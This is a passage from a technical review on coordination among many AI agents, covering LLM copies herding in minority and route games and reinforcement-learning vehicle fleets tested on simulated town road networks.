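If ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, ordinary players choose their favoured side 60% of the time and strong players choose the other side 80% of the time, so f* = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Among 100 players, 10 of them strong, about 56 choose the favoured side and 44 the other, so strong players usually win. With 25 strong players, the sides are equal. With 40, about 56 players choose the other side, so the side that strong players usually choose is now the more crowded one.

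Beyond the threshold, the strong players' advantage depends on whether they herd or share. If they herd, each follows the same rule and ignores the others, and in a large population with these numbers their advantage flips from +0.8 points a round to −0.8. If they share, some of them accept the losing side. With 40 strong players, 26 can join the emptier side before it fills up, and the other 14 lose. Strong players then average +0.3 and ordinary ones −0.2, an advantage of 0.5. In general, the advantage under sharing is 2ε/f, which shrinks as more players adopt the strong model but stays positive. It no longer depends on q, so an even better model would not earn its users more.

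Chong and colleagues ran a pilot with 11 agents, some using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Agents saw the last three winning sides along with their own choices and scores. Each run had 100 rounds, of which only the last 50 counted. The table compares the advantage of the stronger model with the two predictions for a group of this size:

| Strong agents | Share | Measured advantage | If they herd | If they share |
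|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 0.18 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | 0.27 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | 0.55 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

The agents herded. When playing among weaker agents, one strong agent did slightly better than the others, two or three had no advantage, and six did worse than the weaker agents they outnumbered. Eleven copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged −0.40, clearly worse than coin flips, while 11 copies of Flash-Lite averaged −0.26, about the same as coin flips.

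The numbers are rough, since each setting had only one to three runs. The lone agent's advantage of 0.11 has a standard error of 0.13, so it could be chance. The measured threshold, 0.13, is close to the 0.14 that the formula predicts from the agents' estimated behaviour, but the prediction has a 95% range of 0.07 to 0.25. The reversal could begin anywhere between shares of 0.27 and 0.55, because the pilot tested no shares in between.

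The reversal also doesn't prove that the stronger model had predicted what the others would do. Six agents that share any rule form a majority of the 11 whenever they all follow it, and Chong and colleagues calculate that a rule ignoring the crowd would give −0.28, almost the same result. The loss at that point comes from many agents using the same model, and a mediocre model that made equally uniform choices might lose just as much.

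### Why copies choose alike

If a model chooses option i with probability p_i, two independent copies given the same instructions make the same choice with probability

sum of p_i², over every option i

A model that always gives the same answer always collides with its copy, however well it reasons. Reasoning can even cause more collisions if it leads both copies to the same answer. With only two options, identical copies can do no better than flip coins, and they still collide half the time.

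Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured this with 16 language models and 301 people. They asked for such things as a city, a colour or a letter of the alphabet. Some participants could give any answer, others had to match a partner, and others had to differ from one. Each model's partner was a copy of itself. The partners gave the same answer this often:

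| Task | People | Copies of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Give any answer | 14% | 58% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% |

The models responded to the incentive and often reasoned correctly, in writing, that they should pick something obscure. But copies of the same model can settle on the same obscure answer. Collision rates ranged from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma 3 27B.

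The same pattern appears on roads. In the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues with 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes, exactly the time a trip would take if all 15 agents shared one road and all 5 people took the other.

Newer models can do much better in pairs. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that each was playing a single round against a copy of itself. A pair scored 0 if it did as well as at a symmetric equilibrium and 1 if it achieved the best possible joint result. In games that reward players for choosing differently, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86, while several small open-weight models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result.

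Copies with identical instructions couldn't have scored far above 0 in such a game, so something must have distinguished them, most likely their roles as Player 1 and Player 2. If both copies reason that Player 1 should take the first option and Player 2 the second, they never collide. Sinishaw and colleagues' description of the experiment assigns these roles, although they also write that the agents had no player index to break the tie. If the roles explain the result, being alike helped the copies, because each could predict how the other would use its role.

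It is unclear whether this works in larger groups. Sinishaw and colleagues also ran games with four to six agents in two teams, but left out GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash because of the cost. In the congestion game with two options, two open-weight models scored about 0.5 and most of the others scored below 0. With three options, those two also scored slightly below 0.

### Making copies differ

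The obvious remedy is to add randomness. Ballestero and colleagues raised the models' temperature, a setting that makes their output more random. Copies of a model then collided less often, but they became worse at matching when matching was the goal. Even at extreme settings, the models were still worse than people at choosing differently from one another. Asking a model to list many valid answers and then pick one at random also helped. Mori and Johnson found that flipping an agent's final choice 15% of the time kept behaviour more random than raising the temperature did, since a model can word its reasoning differently and still reach the same decision.

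Chong and colleagues gave every agent a private random number each round, which it could use or ignore. The strong agents' choices became less correlated when there were two or six of them, but not when there were three. The numbers did not restore the stronger model's advantage, and they removed the small advantage of a lone strong agent. With six strong agents, the single run gave −0.24 instead of −0.33. Few choices followed the numbers, although Flash-Lite agents playing on their own mentioned them in 88% of their written reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices matched the simplest rule, "choose A if the number is below one half", 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

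The theory suggests a further difficulty, because the right amount of randomness depends on how many strong agents there are. Each would have to replace its choice with a coin flip at a rate slightly above

1 − 2ε(1 − f) / ((2q − 1)f)

With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, a strong agent should therefore flip a coin 50% of the time when 40% of players are strong, and 92% of the time when 80% are. A lone strong agent should never flip. The agents in the pilot didn't know which models the others used, so they had no direct way to find the right rate.

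Ballestero and colleagues also reduced collisions by making the agents more varied, both by giving copies different personas and by pairing different models. Still, when there was no reason to match or differ, different models gave the same answer 36% of the time, compared with 14% for people. Mixing models may also help less as they improve. Chong and colleagues cite a study of models acting as traders, in which different models behaved more alike as their capabilities rose. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed its written reasoning but had little effect on the results.

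A recommender could make the copies act differently by sending each one its own instruction. In the minority game with 11 players, it could send five to one side and six to the other, and rotate the assignments so that everyone wins equally often. The average payoff would rise from −0.40, the result for the Gemini 3.1 Pro copies, to −0.09, the best possible. No player could gain by disobeying alone, because if one of the six switched sides, the other side would become the majority.

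## Tests on real road networks

The route-choice games in earlier sections use a formula to calculate a road's travel time from the number of drivers on it. On real roads, travel time also depends on who reaches a junction first, how long the queue is and whether the light is red. Since at least 2024, a research group at Jagiellonian University in Kraków has been testing learning vehicles on maps of real towns, using a traffic simulator instead of the formula.

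### From a few roads to a town

Drivers in a town leave at different times, and they don't delay one another equally. Psarou and colleagues measured this at a junction where one route has to give way to another. A vehicle on the route without priority was delayed 21 seconds by a vehicle that set off before it and 9.6 seconds by one that set off after it. It delayed those two vehicles by 0 and 1.2 seconds, respectively. Rosenthal's proof that a pure equilibrium exists uses a potential that requires a road to take equally long for everyone on it, so the proof doesn't cover such traffic.

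Real road networks also have too many routes to offer drivers all of them. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, cite real examples with about 10^40 feasible routes. Experimenters therefore offer each driver only three or four, but 1,000 drivers with four routes each can still combine their choices in about 10^602 ways. The usual methods for computing an equilibrium or an optimum need a formula for travel times, which a simulator doesn't provide, so an experimenter can only choose everyone's routes, run the simulation and see how long the trips take.

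### One day in RouteRL

Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *RouteRL*, describe the software behind most of these experiments. Every driver has a fixed origin, destination and departure time. With the settings that the group later used for its benchmark, a simulated day runs as follows:

1. Drivers choose their routes in order of departure. A human driver takes the route with the shortest expected travel time.
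2. An automated vehicle first observes which routes earlier drivers have chosen, and then picks a route according to what it has learned.
3. SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, moves each vehicle through the streets, including queues and traffic lights. Nobody can change route on the way.
4. Human drivers update the expected travel time of the route they took.
5. Each automated vehicle gets a reward, which can combine its own travel time with that of the fleet, the human drivers or everyone.

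Automated vehicles accelerate and keep their distance exactly as human drivers do, so any difference in the results comes from route choice. For the first few hundred days of an experiment, all the drivers are human. Some then switch to automated vehicles, which train for thousands of days while the remaining human drivers usually stop learning. Finally, the vehicles stop learning, and the experimenters measure travel times for about 100 more days.

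The benchmark's "human drivers" are also programs, in effect Q-learners with a learning rate of 0.2 that never explore. They still have reason to try several routes because they start out expecting empty roads. The group chose this simple rule because many of the more realistic settings made traffic unstable. Beating these drivers may be easier or harder for a fleet than beating people.

### Ten vehicles learning at once

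In their February 2025 study, Psarou and colleagues used a network with 22 drivers and two routes. Drivers on the shorter route have to give way at a junction to those on the longer one. Everyone taking the shorter route is an equilibrium, with an average trip of 53.1 seconds. So is everyone taking the longer route, at 65.9 seconds, because a driver who switched alone would have to wait for the others at the junction.

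When one driver switched to an automated vehicle, all seven algorithms tested quickly learned the best route. With ten automated vehicles, five of the seven still chose little better than at random after 8,000 simulated days, or about 22 years. Some had trouble with as few as four vehicles. The other two succeeded, but needed far more days to learn the short route than the long one.

The 12 remaining human drivers average about 51 seconds per trip when nearly everyone takes the short route. With the five algorithms that failed, they averaged 66 to 72 seconds, roughly 30–40% longer. The two successful algorithms also did badly once human drivers could respond by trying the other route. Traffic then moved towards the slow equilibrium, and the average trip took 70 to 72 seconds.

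Psarou and colleagues argue that simulators are too crude to train such vehicles, so each training day could be a day on real streets. A company seems unlikely to let its cars choose routes at random for 22 years. The result with responsive drivers suggests a more likely problem, that a fleet trains successfully against fixed traffic and then fails when people react to it.

The study also shows how easily average travel times can mislead. Starting from the slow equilibrium, one algorithm learned to keep everyone on the long route, so no trip changed. The average still fell from 65.9 seconds for all drivers to 62.5 seconds for the remaining human drivers, because the drivers who switched to automated vehicles happened to have longer trips.

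The optimum is in some doubt even on this tiny network. One setting with central training averages 39.5 seconds for all 22 vehicles, below the supposed optimum of 53.1, so either that average or the optimum is wrong.

### URB: learning algorithms on town maps

The group then built the Urban Routing Benchmark (URB), which uses real maps (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, *URB*, 2025). It has 29 networks, 28 covering parts of the Paris region and one covering the German city of Ingolstadt. For the French networks, the group generated trips from census data, travel surveys and employer locations, and kept those that start within a half-hour period in the morning. They dropped trips for which they couldn't find four different routes, so some of the normal traffic is missing.

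They tested four learning algorithms on three networks, with 40% of the vehicles automated:

- With IQL, each vehicle trains its own neural network to estimate how good each route is.
- With IPPO, each vehicle learns separately how likely it should be to choose each route, and changes these probabilities in small steps.
- MAPPO works like IPPO, but a central network evaluates the whole fleet's choices during training.
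- QMIX combines all the vehicles' estimates into one estimate for the fleet.

The first two algorithms rewarded each vehicle for its own travel time, and the last two for the fleet's. The three baselines were the human learning rule, random choice and "all-or-nothing", which sends every vehicle along the route that would be fastest on empty roads. After 6,000 days of training, the automated vehicles had these average trips, in minutes:

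| | Saint-Arnoult (222 drivers) | Provins (523) | Ingolstadt (1,035) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers before the switch | 3.15 | 2.80 | 4.21 |
| IQL | 3.49 | 3.03 | 4.80 |
| IPPO | 3.34 | 2.92 | 4.72 |
| MAPPO | 3.43 | 3.03 | 4.81 |
| QMIX | 3.12 | 3.14 | 4.55 |
| All-or-nothing | 3.01 | 2.76 | 4.37 |
| Random choice | 3.58 | 3.04 | 4.81 |

These results are the best of three runs, so typical results were probably worse. Only QMIX in Saint-Arnoult beat the human average, by about two seconds, and it did so in two of the three runs. In Provins, QMIX did worse than random choice. Training it for 20,000 days instead of 6,000 didn't help.

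All-or-nothing beat every learning algorithm on all three networks, although it ignores traffic. This suggests that Saint-Arnoult and Provins had too little congestion to test coordination, since a vehicle could do well there by taking the shortest route. When Akman and colleagues made every vehicle in Saint-Arnoult automated, the learning algorithms still didn't beat all-or-nothing. Ingolstadt is a better test, because all-or-nothing did worse there than the human drivers.

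URB also measures speed, distance driven and the time drivers lose during training. In Ingolstadt, the average driver lost 1.2 to 1.8 minutes a day by this last measure, on trips that had taken about 4 minutes. The measure is hard to interpret, because all-or-nothing scores 0.87 minutes there even though it learns nothing and made the average trip only 0.08 minutes longer.

Akman and colleagues state that human drivers' trips became longer in every case. Their figures don't establish this, because the comparison is between the remaining human drivers and the earlier average for everyone, including those who later switched. In Ingolstadt the two averages are almost the same, at about 4.2 minutes. The two-second advantage for QMIX has the same weakness.

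Computing time is also an obstacle. One QMIX run took about 15 hours for Saint-Arnoult and more than 150 hours for Ingolstadt, which helps explain why each setting had only three runs.

### Selfish, social and hostile fleets

In Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, the fleet's goal varies. They simulated 1,200 drivers in Csömör, a small Hungarian town, and replaced 377 of them with automated vehicles. Human drivers could adapt in the last 2,000 days. Average travel times changed as follows:

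| What each vehicle tries to do | Automated vehicles | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten its own trip | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Shorten its own trip and the fleet's | −4.3% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Shorten its own trip and everyone's | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Shorten its own trip and lengthen human drivers' | −4.6% | +0.8% | −0.9% |
| Shorten everyone's trips | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
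| Lengthen human drivers' trips | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

The first four goals had nearly the same effect, because in each case the vehicles crowded onto the best routes and forced some human drivers off them. Openly hostile vehicles slowed human drivers by 5.4% but slowed themselves far more. Human drivers lost a lot of time on some journeys and lost none or even gained time on others.

Vehicles that tried to shorten everyone's trips made the average trip 7% longer, and they would have come closer to their goal by behaving selfishly. Each vehicle probably had too little influence on the average to learn from it, like a car in the Traffic Lane Domain that gets the whole system's score as its reward.

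A fleet that calculates its routes avoids this difficulty. Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, gave a central operator exact knowledge of what the human drivers would do each day. Their 1,000 drivers choose between two roads, where q drivers on a road need

- 5 · (1 + (q/500)²) minutes on the short road
- 15 · (1 + (q/800)²) minutes on the long road

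If drivers care only about time, about 755 take the short road at equilibrium and every trip lasts 16.4 minutes. The best split is close to 600 and 400, which lowers the average to 14.8 minutes but makes the long road 6.5 minutes slower than the short one.

A selfish fleet with a small share of the traffic sends all its vehicles down the short road, and human drivers lose time. When the fleet's share exceeds about 25%, human drivers gain even more than the fleet does. Like a large route planner, a large fleet sends some of its vehicles the long way to reduce delays for the rest, which also benefits the human drivers on the short road.

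In another experiment, drivers could join or leave the fleet. Fleets that deliberately slowed human drivers usually ended up with the most customers, because they made driving oneself less attractive. URB has only one fleet, but Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski (2026) studied both a single fleet and two competing fleets in *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient*. They found that a fleet can attract drivers by making traffic unpredictable for everyone outside it.

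### Better results in 2026

In October 2026, Psarou and colleagues tested Ingolstadt and Provins again with a different algorithm, REINFORCE, which makes a choice more likely after a good reward. When 40% of Ingolstadt's vehicles were automated and selfish, their trips were 3.7% shorter than those of the drivers they replaced. The remaining human drivers' trips became 1.7% longer, and the overall average fell by 0.5%.

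So learning vehicles can beat the simulated human drivers in Ingolstadt, though none of the four algorithms in URB did. The new vehicles also trained for longer (10,000 days) and received an estimated travel time for each route instead of only the choices of earlier drivers. The experiment doesn't show which of these changes mattered.

The automated vehicles' reward then also included the delay they caused others, with a weight of 0.1 relative to their own travel time. Human drivers now lost 1.1% instead of 1.7%, and the overall average fell by 0.9%. Psarou and colleagues say the automated vehicles gained too, but the vehicles' average improved by only 0.05 percentage points, far less than the variation between runs. In an earlier test with ten automated vehicles among 111 drivers in Saint-Arnoult, such a reward saved about five seconds in total across all trips.

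Compared with a weight of 0.1, a weight of 0.2 helped human drivers slightly more but led to a worse overall average. The worse average looks like a failure to learn, because a weight of 1 would make each vehicle's reward match its effect on total travel time.

Psarou and colleagues also tried giving the social reward only to the vehicles whose choices affected traffic most, to reduce the number of extra simulations it requires. Giving it to 40% of the fleet kept about two thirds of the benefit to human drivers with about 40% fewer extra simulations. When only the most influential 10% received it, their trips became 0.2% longer, while the rest of the fleet saved 4.2%. The owners of the 10% would therefore have a reason to switch back to the selfish reward.

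### What the town maps add and lose

Simulated towns expose problems that a four-node network can't. In *RouteRL*, IQL earned the best rewards in an Ingolstadt example with 20 automated vehicles among 100 drivers. In URB, with about 414 automated vehicles among 1,035 drivers, it did no better than random choice. Drivers in a town also make many different journeys, so an experimenter can see which of them are worse off when the average improves.

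Results on real road networks are harder to interpret because the gap between equilibrium and optimum is not known. A saving of 3.7% in Ingolstadt could be most of what is possible or very little, whereas on the Braess network it would be a known share of that gap. It is also harder to find out why an algorithm failed, because each run is slow and towns differ in many ways.

None of these experiments tests route advice. Automated vehicles always take the route that their algorithm picks, so a fleet with 40% of the traffic resembles a recommender that 40% of drivers always obey. Most of the experiments also keep the other drivers' habits fixed while the fleet learns, which removes the reactions that make advice difficult.

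### What a sound report contains

None of these studies reports everything needed to judge a way of coordinating traffic in a town. A sound report would include:

- An estimate of how close traffic is to an equilibrium. The test for Q-learners, moving one agent at a time, also works here. For 1,035 drivers with four routes each, it takes 3,105 extra simulations, far fewer than the four million needed to train a fleet with social rewards.
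- The best assignment that anyone has found by any method. The true optimum can't be worse than this, and it can't be much better than the total travel time on empty roads. Simple rules such as all-or-nothing belong in the same table.
- Results for several numbers of drivers and several shares of participants, with enough traffic to cause real congestion.
- Travel times for people who don't take part, comparing the same people before and after and listing different journeys separately.
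- Travel times during learning as well as afterwards, from every run and not only the best one. The final test should let the other drivers respond.
- Results when some drivers ignore the advice, along with the time that one driver could save by ignoring it.

The last item can change our judgment of a recommender. In the two-road network of Jamróz and colleagues, suppose a recommender sends 600 drivers down the short road and 400 down the long one. If a tenth of the 400 take the short road anyway, the recommender still preserves more than 90% of the improvement in the average trip over the equilibrium. If a quarter do, it preserves less than 60%. Any one of the 400 could save about six and a half minutes by switching to the short road while everyone else complied.
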